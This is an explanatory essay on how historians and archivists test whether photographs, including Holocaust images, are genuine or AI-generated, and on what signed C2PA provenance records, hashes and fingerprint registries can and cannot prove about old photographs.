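A cheaper first step would be a chain of retellings. One participant would see a false photograph and describe the event to a second, who would describe it to a third, and so on. Other chains would start from a genuine photograph or from text alone. Researchers could record how many retellings a false detail persists through, and whether it lasts longer when the first person knew the photograph was fake.

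## How historians and archivists test a photograph and what rules they have set

Unlike the researchers in these memory experiments, who had made or chosen the fake pictures, a historian with a doubtful photograph has to find out whether it is fake. Historians do this through source criticism, which they applied to written documents before photography existed and to photographs before AI. They ask where an object came from, and then whether its contents fit what other sources show. Most of this method works unchanged on AI-generated pictures because it relies more on a picture's history than on its pixels.

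### The earliest known copy

The easiest check is to look for the oldest datable copy. A reverse image search finds copies on the web, and historians can search newspapers, catalogues and books of photographs for earlier ones. A copy in a book from 1980, as with the famous pictures of Auschwitz, rules out AI generation.

How old a copy must be to rule out AI generation depends on what the picture shows. Software could generate convincing faces of nonexistent people by about 2019, but tools that generate convincing scenes from a text prompt became widely available only in 2022. A copy from 2020 is therefore stronger evidence against AI generation for a crowded street scene than for a single portrait. A copy from before 2014, when researchers introduced the type of network used to generate those faces, rules out AI generation for practically any picture.

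Finding an old copy is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose a historian thinks a picture is equally likely to be genuine or AI-generated. Suppose also that old copies of 60 percent of genuine press photographs turn up in a search, and that one AI picture in 1,000 seems to have an old copy because of a wrong date. If the search finds a copy, the probability that the picture is genuine becomes

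0.60 / (0.60 + 0.001) ≈ 99.8 percent

The table compares this with family snapshots, assuming that only 2 percent of them have an old copy that a search would find. All the starting figures are invented for illustration.

| | Press photograph | Family snapshot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability genuine if the search finds an old copy | 99.8 percent | 95 percent |
| Probability genuine if it finds nothing | 29 percent | 49.5 percent |

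An empty search should make a historian suspicious of a picture of a famous event, but it reveals almost nothing about a snapshot.

The copy has to show the same picture, not just carry the same caption. The caption of the fake "Bengali woman" led to a genuine photograph from 2013 that showed other people. A web page's date may also not apply to the image it now shows, because a site owner can replace an image without changing its address. Forgers can also plant copies that appear old. John Drewe, whom a London court convicted in 1999, sold fake modern paintings and invented a history for them by slipping false records and doctored catalogues into museum archives. Two old copies in unrelated libraries are therefore much stronger evidence than one.

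A copy that predates AI image generators rules out AI generation, but the picture may still be staged or mislabeled. The picture of the burning Reichstag passes this test, yet it comes from a film made in 1955, 22 years after the fire.

### Negatives, prints and custody

The next step is to find the physical original. A negative is best, because it was in the camera, and the other frames on the strip show what the photographer took before and after. A print is weaker evidence, but its paper and any stamps on the back can contradict the claimed date. In the 1950s, manufacturers began adding brighteners, which glow under ultraviolet light, to photographic paper. In the late 1990s, collectors found brighteners in prints supposedly made by the American photographer Lewis Hine, who died in 1940. Hine had taken the pictures, but someone had printed them after his death.

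A forger can print an AI-generated picture on old paper, so the historian also needs to know who has had the print and how each person got it. These records are often thin, even for important material. In 2007 an anonymous donor gave the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum an album of 116 photographs of SS staff relaxing in and around Auschwitz. An American soldier had found the album in Frankfurt in 1946, and it did not name its owner. Museum staff identified the owner as Karl Höcker, an SS officer at the camp. According to the museum, the clues included the dates of the photographs and the adjutant's cords on his uniform.

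### Places, shadows and captions

One way historians test a photograph is to compare it with what they already know. They look for other frames from the same occasion, match buildings with plans and aerial photographs, and check uniforms against the regulations of the time. Weather records can contradict a caption that mentions snow.

Shadows can do the same. The greatest height the sun reaches on a given day is

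90° − latitude + declination

where the declination is the latitude at which the sun stands directly overhead that day, counted as negative south of the equator. Auschwitz lies at about 50° north. On 27 January, the day Soviet troops arrived in 1945, the declination is about −18.5°, so the sun never climbs above 21.5°. A person 1.70 metres tall then casts a shadow of at least

1.70 / tan 21.5° ≈ 4.3 metres

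on level ground. If people in a picture of that day have short shadows, the caption is wrong or nobody took the picture at all. An image generator does not calculate the sun's position, though it may get the shadows right by luck, and an overcast sky makes the test useless.

The last step is to check the caption's names, dates and events against records that someone else made for another purpose. Historians can reject some captions without any research. *Protecting Trust in Historical Images* (2025), a post on the blog Genealogy's Star, illustrates this with an AI-generated colour "photograph" of ancestors from the 1700s, before photography existed.

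### The Auschwitz Album

The photographs that most people associate with arrivals at Auschwitz come from a single album. It shows Jews from Hungary arriving at Birkenau in 1944, the SS sorting them on the railway ramp, and groups on their way to the gas chambers. In *The “Auschwitz Album”*, Bruttmann, Kreutzmüller and Hördler (2018) analysed it as critically as historians would a written document. The album is a useful example because it is certainly genuine yet does badly on some of the steps.

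The date of the earliest copy is well established. The album was an exhibit at Adolf Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem in 1961 and at the Frankfurt Auschwitz trials of 1963–65, where it helped convict an SS man who appears in one of the pictures. These trials took place more than fifty years before image generators could have made such pictures.

The album once held 197 prints, of which 192 survive, and there are no negatives. Nobody has found a second copy, although Wilhelm Brasse, a prisoner who worked in the camp's photographic unit, said there had been fifteen copies. One photograph appears twice, with different margins. Bruttmann and colleagues infer that somebody assembled this copy from leftover prints.

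The record of custody starts only in 1945, when Lili Jacob found the album at the Dora camp, in a cupboard in a room where SS men had lived. She had arrived on one of the transports and recognised people from it in the pictures. She gave some of the pictures to other survivors in the 1950s, and added a few photographs of her own and some notes in Czech, according to *Reportage criminel* (Dreyfus, 2025), a review of the three historians' later book. The album went to Yad Vashem in 1980. No known archive document mentions it, and nobody knows for certain who first owned it.

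Witnesses fill part of this gap. Jacob and another survivor, Esther Goldstein, appear in the pictures and identified many of the other people. Brasse named the main photographers as Bernhard Walter, the head of the photographic unit, and his deputy Ernst Hofmann. Walter at first denied having been on the ramp, then admitted it, but he did not admit taking the pictures. Brasse also said that another prisoner, Tadeusz Myszkowski, had made the chapter titles. The SS transferred Myszkowski to Sachsenhausen in September 1944, so the album can hardly be later than that summer.

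The details are the most convincing evidence. The trains consisted of many types of wagon from several countries, and no two had the same sequence, so photographs that show the same sequence show the same train. By matching wagons and recurring faces, Bruttmann and colleagues sorted the pictures into about a dozen series. Some wagons carry Hungarian names and the number of people inside. The yellow stars are crude and all different, some just strips of cloth, and none has the word for "Jew" that stars from France or the Netherlands carried. This fits Hungary, where a decree of 31 March 1944 forced Jews to improvise their own. A forger would have had to keep the wagons, faces and stars consistent across almost 200 pictures, long before any historian thought of comparing them.

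The method also showed that the album covers several transports, although for decades books presented it as the story of one transport on one day. In 2018 Bruttmann and colleagues counted at least seven transports on the ramp. Their later book, as Dreyfus summarises it, identifies ten series that the photographers took between early May and early August 1944, including three that show selections from known transports. Construction work helped with the dating, because records show when particular trenches existed.

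Exact dates are hard to establish. A list of trains passing through Košice suggests that Jacob's transport arrived on 26 May with 2,602 people, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum gives the same date. For Goldstein's transport, from the town of Técső, the list shows a train on 28 May, the museum says 29 or 30 May, and Yad Vashem says the deportations from Técső had ended by the 26th. Bruttmann and colleagues infer that three photographs were taken on a Sunday, either 22 or 29 May, because laundry is drying and prisoners are standing about in the background. But both dates were Mondays in 1944, and the Sundays were the 21st and the 28th. However, 29 May was Whit Monday, which may also have been a day of rest.

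The SS also staged several of the photographs. One shows SS men about to open the doors of a full train while an empty one stands beside it, as if the work never paused. In a later frame, the unloading has only just begun, although the empty train has left and prisoners have cleared the ramp. The men had therefore posed for the first picture, perhaps a quarter of an hour earlier. For a famous picture of a selection, the SS stopped the process for several minutes while the photographer climbed down from a wagon roof. The victims and the selection were real, but the calm order was partly for the camera. Most transports also arrived at night, which the album does not show.

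### The same steps on a fake

The polished portrait of Helena Waterman-de Jong on the Facebook page "90's History" fails four of the five steps. The earliest known copy is from 2025. The page offered no negative or print, and the trail of custody ends there, on a page that had a different name the year before. The comparison is decisive because the Auschwitz Memorial had already published a genuine, grainy photograph of her, as Jewish News reported.

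However, the caption passes because the page had copied facts about a real victim from the Memorial. A careful reader who checked only the name and date would have accepted the portrait.

The American actor Michael Rapaport posted an AI-generated camp scene. There was apparently no genuine photograph to compare it with, so the Auschwitz Memorial examined the story that came with it. In Briefly's *Auschwitz Memorial Condemns Michael Rapaport for Posting Fake, AI-Generated Image*, the Memorial points out that the man's name, "Henek", is a misspelling of Heniek, that the post gives no surname, and that the camp orchestras played mainly for columns of prisoners marching to and from work and did not accompany people to their deaths. The misspelling is weak evidence, since genuine captions are full of misspelt Polish names. The mistake about the orchestras matters more, but it discredits only the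 story, and forgers can also put false stories under real photographs.

The picture of Léon Gorfinkel's invented birthday party is harder to disprove. It shows a different scene from any known photograph of him, so differences between them don't prove it false, and no archive has records against which to check details such as the cake. The best argument against it is that its source is unknown. Archivists usually presume that a photograph is authentic, but that presumption depends on a known source. Anyone who wants to use an old-looking picture that first appears on an anonymous page should have to show that it is authentic.

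### Where the method runs out

Orphaned family photographs have no earlier copies and often no names. Genealogists can date one by the sitter's collar or hat, or by the studio's printed address, because old city directories list when the studio was there. But they need the original to use these clues. The Quantum Record shows a portrait of Margaret Thompson from about 1885 that a relative gave to Google's Gemini in September 2025, asking only for a black-and-white conversion, better contrast and the removal of spots. Gemini also changed her face and neckline and left out her brooch. If the family had kept only this version, a genealogist would have lost a clue to her identity and would be dating the portrait by an altered neckline.

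Digital donations are a growing problem for archives. In *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from a group led by the Library of Congress, Murray and Sternfeld (2026) ask how an archivist can tell whether AI has altered a photojournalist's pictures of a news event. They do not give a procedure, but source criticism suggests one. The archivist can ask for the camera's unprocessed files and all the frames from that day, including the bad ones. A forger would then have to invent a consistent series, which is harder than inventing one picture, though image generators are getting better at it. If the donor offers scans, the archivist should ask to see the prints.

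The archive should also compute a cryptographic hash of each file on arrival. This short value changes if the file is altered, so the archive can use it to detect later changes, but it cannot show what happened before the donation.

All of this takes time that small archives don't have. At one hour per picture, a gift of 5,000 photographs would occupy one person for about three years. A volunteer could check 100 at random instead. If all of them are genuine, she can be about 95 percent confident that less than 3 percent of the gift is fake, because

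0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

But 3 percent of 5,000 is still 150 pictures, and the sample would miss a single planted fake 98 times out of 100. She would do better to spend the hours on the pictures that would change what historians believe.

The Trust in Archives Initiative's *New Tools to Support Archives in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) describes a free toolkit that a coalition of archivists, film researchers and technologists released in April 2026. The toolkit includes questions about authenticity for archivists to ask before they accept a collection, when refusing it is still easy.

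Even a well-staffed archive can vouch only for its own copy of a photograph. Murray and Sternfeld note that pictures tend to lose their documentation once they circulate on social media and other platforms. People who find an Auschwitz photograph on Facebook usually see none of the evidence that historians have collected about it.

### The rules of three professions

Genealogists have the strictest rules. The advice to label altered pictures, cite the original and never use the result as evidence comes from a November 2025 statement included in the Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy's *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogy* (2026). The statement also covers wholly AI-generated images. The ban on using these images as evidence is the most valuable rule because it still works when people disagree about how much an image has changed. A moderator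 on FamilySearch, again giving a personal opinion, argued that even labels fail because later users often treat the pictures as proof.

These rules have less official support than they seem to. The National Genealogical Society in the United States adopted the Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy's *Guiding Principles for Responsible AI in Genealogy* (2025), and other professional bodies endorsed them. But those principles are general and call for disclosure only "as context requires", and the endorsements explicitly exclude the statement on images.

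Documentary researchers have written the most detailed rules. The Archival Producers Alliance's *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* (2024) asks filmmakers to put a temporary watermark on AI material while they edit, so that nobody mistakes it for archive footage. It also asks for a cue sheet, like the ones used for film music, that lists each item's prompt, software version, date and every place it appears. A note in the credits is not enough to tell viewers what is synthetic, because schools and advertisers show excerpts. Audiences should also be told when a film animates a still photograph, since they may otherwise assume that a film camera was there.

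Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real* (2024) explains that these rules arose from a worry about filmmakers taking material from earlier films. The DEFA shots of the burning Reichstag spread in this way, and a cue sheet would have shown Paul Rotha that they came from a feature film. According to Nieman Lab, the alliance sent its guidelines to Netflix, Amazon and other streaming companies. The guidelines are only recommendations, so these companies do not have to follow them.

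The white paper of February 2026, which the Library of Congress announced on its blog, calls on institutions to do research, work together, press technology companies for suitable standards, and share results quickly, including failures. An abstract in the bibliography of the International Council on Archives says it is "not a 'how-to' manual" (Library of Congress). The paper also concludes that neither watermarks nor deepfake detection yet meets the standard of trust that archives need.

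| | Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy | Archival Producers Alliance | Murray and Sternfeld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For whom | Family historians | Documentary makers | Libraries, archives and museums |
| Main demand | Label, cite, never use as evidence | Tell the audience and keep a record | Research and cooperation |
| AI restoration and enlargement | Covered | Mostly excluded | No specific rule |

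The most important disagreement is in the row on restoration. The producers exclude minor retouching, restoration and enlargement unless a change could mislead viewers about a source's meaning. That made sense when restoration meant removing scratches, but the same command can now replace a face, as it did with Margaret Thompson's. An editor who believes a tool only sharpens the image has no reason to enter it on the cue sheet. The genealogists' rule is safer, and the producers could adopt it by requiring a cue sheet entry for any software that generates new detail.

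None of the three documents explains how to test a doubtful photograph, and guidance from national archives and historians' associations is also hard to find. *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists*, from the Archives and Records Association, the professional body for the UK and Ireland, is about preparing collections for use with AI. FADGI's draft recommendations are more practical, but they mainly cover how institutions should document their own files.

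### Whether invented images are ever acceptable

The Auschwitz Memorial rejects AI-generated pictures of victims, whatever the intention behind them. It objects partly because they mislead, which a good label could largely fix. But it also says, in a statement PetaPixel quotes, that such images risk "turning remembrance into fictionalized performance". A label would not fix this, because an invented face still takes the place of a real person who cannot consent.

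Some scholars of memory are more open to synthetic images. In *The Mnemonic Paradox*, Makhortykh (2026) warns about fakes but sees promising uses by artists and activists. His example is "Pedanterie – the Auschwitz Laundry", a project of the Konrad Wolf Film University in Babelsberg. The Archival Producers Alliance also sees potential in AI for stories that people suppressed or never recorded. This argument is strongest where the lack of photographs results from injustice, as with enslaved people. But the pictures of Elisabeth Schiemann show how easily such a project can replace the person it is meant to honour.

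The historian Abe Gibson took the calmest view in an essay for the American Historical Association (2021). He recalls that people also feared the printing press and photography would undermine historical evidence and testimony, and says those fears proved wrong. He suggests that students could write well-researched scripts for animated historical figures and have them debate each other. But he also sees legitimate reasons for concern, and mentions the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that has fed antisemitism for more than a century.

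Gibson is right that historians coped with earlier fakes, and their methods still work. But he wrote before anyone could generate a convincing picture by typing a sentence, and his own example shows that a forgery can do great harm long after scholars expose it. Printing did not destroy historical evidence, partly because people learned to compare editions and check sources, but few Facebook users can do the same for every picture in their feed.

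The two sides could agree on more if artists avoided the look of a photograph. A drawing of a prisoner for whom no photograph survives can show what witnesses described, and nobody will mistake it for evidence even if the caption disappears. Drawings would not satisfy people who object to any invented face, but they would remove the danger to the historical record. An artist who insists on photographic realism should have to explain why the work needs it.

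## Signed provenance records and what they can prove about old photographs

An archive can attach its account of a photograph to the file, so that people who find a copy elsewhere can see who vouched for it. The most widely supported way to do this is a Content Credential, a signed record in a format developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). More than 300 organisations and individuals take part in the coalition, including Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The coalition designed the system mainly for new pictures. Archives can also use it for old ones, but it proves less about them than many people assume.

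### From a 1945 print to a signed file

Suppose an archive holds a print of people clearing rubble from a Hamburg street in 1945 and scans it on 4 March 2026. Its software computes a cryptographic hash of the image. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is always 256 bits long, and changing a single bit of the image changes about half of the bits in the hash.

The software then builds a manifest, which has three parts according to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification. The *assertions* are individual statements about the file. The *claim* lists the assertions together with a hash of each one, and the *claim signature* seals the claim. C2PA (2025) explains that two assertions are compulsory: one about what the signer did to the file, and one that ties the manifest to the image, normally through its hash. The manifest for the Hamburg scan might contain these four:

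| Assertion | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| The file is a scan of a photographic print | The archive's word |
| The archive scanned it on 4 March 2026 | The archive's equipment and records |
| The print dates from 1945, photographer unknown | The archive's catalogue |
| The hash of the image | A calculation that anyone can repeat |

To sign the claim, the archive uses a secret number, its private key. It publishes a matching public key for checking the signature. RSA, one of the methods C2PA permits, works roughly like this with toy numbers. The archive publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. If the hash of the claim is 5, the signature is

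5⁷ mod 33 = 14

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. Someone who wants to check it computes

14³ mod 33 = 5

and gets the hash back. Real keys have hundreds of digits, which makes the secret number impractical to work out from the public ones.

An outside certificate authority issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to the archive. An outside timestamp authority receives a hash, adds the current time and signs the result, which shows that the signed file existed by then.

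A year later a student downloads the scan and opens it in a checking tool. The tool tests the signature, looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities, recomputes the image's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If everything matches, the student sees the archive's name and its statements about the print.

### A changed pixel, a crop and an upload

If someone brightens one pixel of the scan, the image's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and the tool reports a mismatch. The tool cannot determine whether an edit removed a speck of dust or a person. A forger could write the new hash into the manifest, but this would change the claim and invalidate the old signature. Making a new signature in the archive's name requires the archive's private key.

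Suppose instead that a newspaper crops the picture and signs the result. Its software adds a second manifest, which lists the archive's scan as an "ingredient" and records the crop. A reader can see both signatures, but the reader's tool can check only the hash of the cropped picture because the reader doesn't have the missing pixels. Unless the archive's manifest includes a small preview of the full picture, the reader has to trust the newspaper that the crop came from the archive's scan. A preview would be valuable for a photograph like the one of Stalin and nine other delegates, since cropping can remove people just as retouching can. A dishonest editor can also discard the archive's manifest and sign the crop as a new picture.

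Uploading usually does the most damage to a signed record. Most platforms convert pictures to save space and drop the manifest when they do, and taking a screenshot has the same effect. The picture looks unchanged, but a student who finds it there can't tell from the copy that the archive ever signed it. FADGI, the US group that writes guidance for digital collections, calls this removal the most common form of tampering, although a platform may not intend to deceive anyone.

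### What the signature proves

When every check succeeds, the signature proves that someone with the archive's key signed these statements about exactly this file, no later than the timestamp. This is useful to an archive whose pictures other people alter, because nobody can pass off an altered version as one that the archive signed.

The signature cannot show what happened to the Hamburg print between its exposure in 1945 and the first signature 81 years later. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera that could sign its own pictures was the Leica M11-P, released in October 2023. If a forger had printed an AI-generated picture on old paper and the archive had accepted it, the archive would have signed the scan in good faith and every check would succeed. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and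 colleagues (2026) point out that a signer can add a credential to existing media at any time, and that how far anyone should believe the content depends on how far they trust the signer.

The signature also does not show that the scene was real. When the specification came out, Lynch wrote in *C2PA Industry Specification for Content Provenance* that "there is no magic here" that would ensure a clip shows something that happened. The specification lets a publisher certify what it published and others confirm that they have a true copy. The staged photographs in the Auschwitz Album, for example, could all carry valid credentials.

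Signed provenance records don't always protect captions. C2PA lets software leave some ordinary metadata out of the hash, so an archive that wants to protect its caption should put it in the manifest. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues changed the location recorded in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026). The text of a Facebook post is not in the picture file, so someone could post a correctly signed photograph of one famine as a picture of another, and the signature would remain valid.

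### Why a missing credential means so little

Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports on 31,734 results from an AI image checker run by the Japanese company Uravation. Only 5.8 percent of the images had C2PA data, and 87.3 percent had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. The sample is not typical of the web because people choose which images to submit. The share with C2PA data is probably far lower among old photographs.

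Suppose that one genuine old photograph in 1,000 online has a credential, and that 5 percent of AI-generated fakes do, because some generators attach one automatically. These figures are invented. If a picture is equally likely to be genuine or fake to begin with, and it has no credential, the probability that it is genuine is

0.999 / (0.999 + 0.95) ≈ 51 percent

The missing credential is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and here it slightly favours the photograph.

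Viewers may distrust a photograph because it has no credential. In *AI is Coming for the Past, too*, a New York Times essay, Shapiro and Mattmann (2024) warned that once people learn to distrust unmarked content, everything older becomes easier to question. Their concern was watermarks, but it applies equally to credentials. Archives that sign their scans should therefore explain that most genuine photographs, including nearly all the others in their own collections, have no credential.

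### Security flaws and expiring certificates

Golaszewski and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that C2PA does not yet meet its own security goals. If a key is stolen, the certificate authority can revoke the matching certificate, but C2PA does not require validation tools to check for revocation. In one case, someone had used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but months later one tool still showed the signature as valid while another showed it as invalid. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence for now.

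They also found that someone can replace a manifest's timestamp without detection. This may be less serious than it sounds for an old photograph, because an honest timestamp authority stamps only the present time. A replacement from such an authority can make a scan look newer but not older. An archive that keeps its signed master file can also show the original stamp. A stolen key is a bigger danger, because a forger could use it to put an archive's name on an invented picture.

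A signed provenance record can fail validation as it ages, even without an attacker. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed when Golaszewski and colleagues tested it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Certificates expire, and a manifest without a trusted timestamp expires with them. C2PA's remedy is to add a timestamp before the certificate expires, along with evidence that nobody had revoked it. A tool can then confirm that the signature was valid when the archive made it.

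An archive has to keep renewing the timestamps on such manifests, even though C2PA's specification describes the manifests as valid indefinitely. The timestamp authority's certificate also expires, and mathematicians may break today's signature methods, so the archive has to add each new timestamp while the previous one is still trustworthy. If it did so every ten years, the signature would need eight renewals to last as long as the Hamburg print already has with only dry storage.

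### Restoring a lost credential

An archive can keep a copy of a picture's manifest in a searchable online database, which C2PA calls a manifest repository, in case the original manifest is lost. One way to let people look up the missing manifest is an invisible watermark that holds an identification number. The archive would add the watermark to the copies it publishes and leave the master scan untouched.

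The other way is a fingerprint, which software calculates from the picture's appearance without changing it. A simple method shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 pixels and produces 64 bits by writing 1 for each pixel brighter than average and 0 for each darker one. When a platform compresses the picture, its cryptographic hash changes completely, but its fingerprint might change by only two or three bits. The database can therefore accept any stored picture whose fingerprint differs by no more than a set number of bits, for example 10.

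This tolerance leads to false matches. If fingerprints were random, the chance that two unrelated pictures differed in 10 bits or fewer would be

[C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,10)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1 in 100 million

where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits differ. In a database of 10 million photographs, about one search in ten would still produce a false match. Real photographs resemble each other more than random numbers do, so this simple method would do worse. Better fingerprints make fewer errors, but C2PA still recommends that a person compare the pictures. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints useful for manual investigation and unsuitable for automatic verdicts.

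An altered photograph is an even harder case. Adding a smile to an S-21 portrait would hardly change its 8-by-8 version, so a search would probably return the museum's credential for the original. This is very helpful if the viewer sees both portraits side by side, but a website that shows only a tick and the museum's name would be presenting the altered portrait as authentic.

### Checksums, timestamps and registries

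Archives had ways to record a file's history long before Content Credentials. Many use PREMIS, a metadata standard that Murray and Sternfeld trace to a working group active from 2003 to 2005. A PREMIS record lists each event in the life of a file, such as a scan or a conversion, with its date, its result and the person or software responsible. It also holds a checksum, such as a cryptographic hash. But these records stay in the archive's systems when a copy of the picture leaves the archive.

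JPEG Trust, an international standard, is closer to a Content Credential. Murray and Potter (2025) describe it in *C2PA for G+LAM* as an implementation of C2PA for JPEG. The standard also covers trust profiles, which let an organisation set its own conditions for trusting a picture.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checksum in a PREMIS record | The archive's file has not changed since the archive recorded it | Outsiders have to trust the archive's records |
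| JPEG Trust | Who signed a picture, and whether it meets the user's conditions | Three of its parts were still drafts in August 2026 |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by a certain date | It contains nothing about who made the picture or what it shows |
| Public registry of fingerprints | The picture resembles one in a known collection | A genuine photograph may be missing from the registry |

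If an archive recorded a file's checksum in 2012 and the file still gives the same value, the file existed in 2012, before anyone could have generated it with AI. A Content Credential signed in 2026 cannot show this. However, the archive could have changed its own records, so a sceptic would want a copy of the checksum held outside the archive's control.

Between 2017 and 2019, the University of Surrey, Britain's National Archives and two partners tried to provide such copies through Project ARCHANGEL, which stored hashes of archive files on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each block includes a hash of the one before it, so nobody can rewrite an old entry undetected. Murray and Sternfeld judge the idea technically feasible but demanding, because several institutions have to run and maintain the system. One test covered only a small collection of videos, with a limit of 256 minutes.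 If archives had recorded hashes of their scanned photographs on a large scale at the time, they would now have independent evidence that those scans are older than today's image generators. Recording them now can still protect the scans against later fakes.

Shapiro and Mattmann proposed doing this for a much larger part of the historical record. They suggest that AI companies could store time-stamped versions of newspapers and other documents, since these companies have already collected much of the world's digitised material. The originals would not need to be public, because people could compare hashes. They expect this to make later forgeries "instantly detectable", which is too optimistic. An ordinary hash fails to match even a harmless compressed copy, so the registry would need fingerprints. It could then expose an altered version of a photograph it contains, but it could not distinguish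 an invented picture of an undocumented event from a genuine unregistered photograph, since neither would match anything.

### What libraries and archives are doing

The Library of Congress started a working group on C2PA in January 2025 with other US government bodies, libraries, archives and museums. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity*, by Potter, Brador and Murray, lists the group's 14 "user stories", which are questions about possible uses. Members asked how C2PA could document an institution's care of a particular copy, link a derivative to its original, or certify that a redacted record is authentic. Other questions concern donated files that already have credentials and the accuracy of historical maps, which people use to support land claims.

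The stories mostly concern files in an institution's care, and none covers how to establish that an old photograph is genuine, which is a sensible limit. A reader nevertheless warned in the comments that the group should not promise more than C2PA can deliver, and said that simpler and more robust options exist. The Library replied that C2PA was one option among several.

FADGI's draft of August 2026 takes the same position. It sets out six criteria and describes four levels of progress for each. At level 1 an institution plans what it needs, at level 2 it creates workflows, at level 3 it requires consistent standards, and at level 4 it tests whether they work. For the Hamburg print, the criteria would raise questions like these:

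| FADGI criterion | A question for the archive |
| --- | --- |
| Awareness and engagement | Who records where the print and the scan came from? |
| Tamper evident to tamper resistant/proof | Would anyone notice a changed pixel? |
| Metadata binding and granularity | Does the record still belong to the right file after a conversion? |
| AI attribution | Did software use AI to remove scratches, and which software? |
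| Substantiation | Can the public see the evidence for the date? |
| System interoperability and sustainability | Can the archive move the record to a new system? |

The higher levels do not require more advanced technology. An archive can reach level 4 with checksums and PREMIS if it tests them regularly and keeps the results. FADGI suggests this route for institutions that do not need digital signatures. An appendix roughly maps PREMIS fields to C2PA fields, so an archive can start with PREMIS and convert its records later.

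FADGI's most useful advice for old photographs is in its criterion on AI. It wants institutions to distinguish between information they have verified, statements by an identified source and information that nobody can independently verify. Archives should apply this distinction to the whole manifest. The scan date of the Hamburg print would then count as verified, and a date that a donor remembered would not look equally certain just because it has the same signature.

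Actual use is still at an early stage. *2025 Content Credentials Progress Report* (Zellner, Sluzenski and Warner, 2025) describes plans at Northwestern University's libraries. The team chose a short set of fields, including the title, the date and format of the original, the creator and a permanent link to the catalogue. Someone who found a stray copy could follow the link to the full record. By December 2025 the team had made mock-ups but had not yet tested signing.

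Starling Lab, a project of Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, is developing ways to protect the foundation's 56,000 testimonies of Holocaust survivors by combining C2PA with decentralised storage and blockchain records. Commercial software may lead more institutions to adopt C2PA. blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) reports that Fotoware, a Norwegian company, has added Content Credentials to its software for managing picture collections. No large archive seems to have reported that it routinely signs its scans of historical photographs.

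News organisations have moved faster, because they can sign a picture from the start. At a 2026 meeting of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster said it had used C2PA in production for a year. Nikon, Canon and Google have joined Leica in selling cameras or phones that support C2PA. Historians in 2080 may therefore have signed original photographs of some events of the 2020s.

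### How often platforms keep and show credentials

In October 2025, reporters made a video with OpenAI's generator Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential and uploaded it to eight social platforms. All eight removed the credential, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube told users that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see.

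Checking for labels is a more lenient test, since a platform can read a credential, add a label and then discard the credential. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that autumn, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 new items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

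Part of the problem is that companies write and read different kinds of metadata. According to the IPTC's analysis of the March results, Meta's generator marked pictures with an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA. Instagram appeared to read the ordinary field and ignore C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but it recognised OpenAI's C2PA data and not Google's, which followed a different version of the specification.

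All three tests used new AI-generated material. Nobody seems to have tested platforms by uploading signed scans of historical photographs. The results could be worse, because a platform that searches credentials for signs of AI has no reason to display one that identifies a file as a "scan of a photographic print".

There are signs of improvement. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. From January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to retain provenance data where technically feasible. Users can also ask Google's Gemini app to check a file for credentials, as Indicator reported in May 2026, but this works only if the file still has them.

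### Cost, privacy and the trust list

Signing a file is quick, but most of the work at Northwestern lies in preparing the information. Zellner and colleagues expect that standardising the metadata from cameras, software and outside scanning companies and converting it to C2PA's format will take substantial effort. The library's repository does not record what happens to a file after it arrives. Its image server is another difficulty, because such servers often create a resized copy for each visitor. Every copy has a different hash, so the library would have to sign each one or link to a credential stored elsewhere.

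The signer's certificate may also cost money. Northwestern can get secure email certificates for free through an existing agreement, and the team planned to try those first because C2PA accepts them. However, since May 2025 C2PA has restricted its official trust list to certificates issued specifically for signing manifests. A public tool would therefore probably find Northwestern's signature mathematically correct but report the signer as unrecognised, which is not much better than no signature for a viewer who has never heard of the library.

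Credentials can also identify people who want to stay anonymous. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a filmmaker gives her name and email address while installing C2PA-enabled software. She later wants to send journalists footage of a company's misconduct anonymously, but the credential could identify her even though she never used AI. Archives also have anonymous sources, such as the donor of the Höcker album, and a similar donor today might bring scans with a name hidden in the manifest. C2PA allows an archive to remove the statement containing the name, provided the manifest shows that something was removed.

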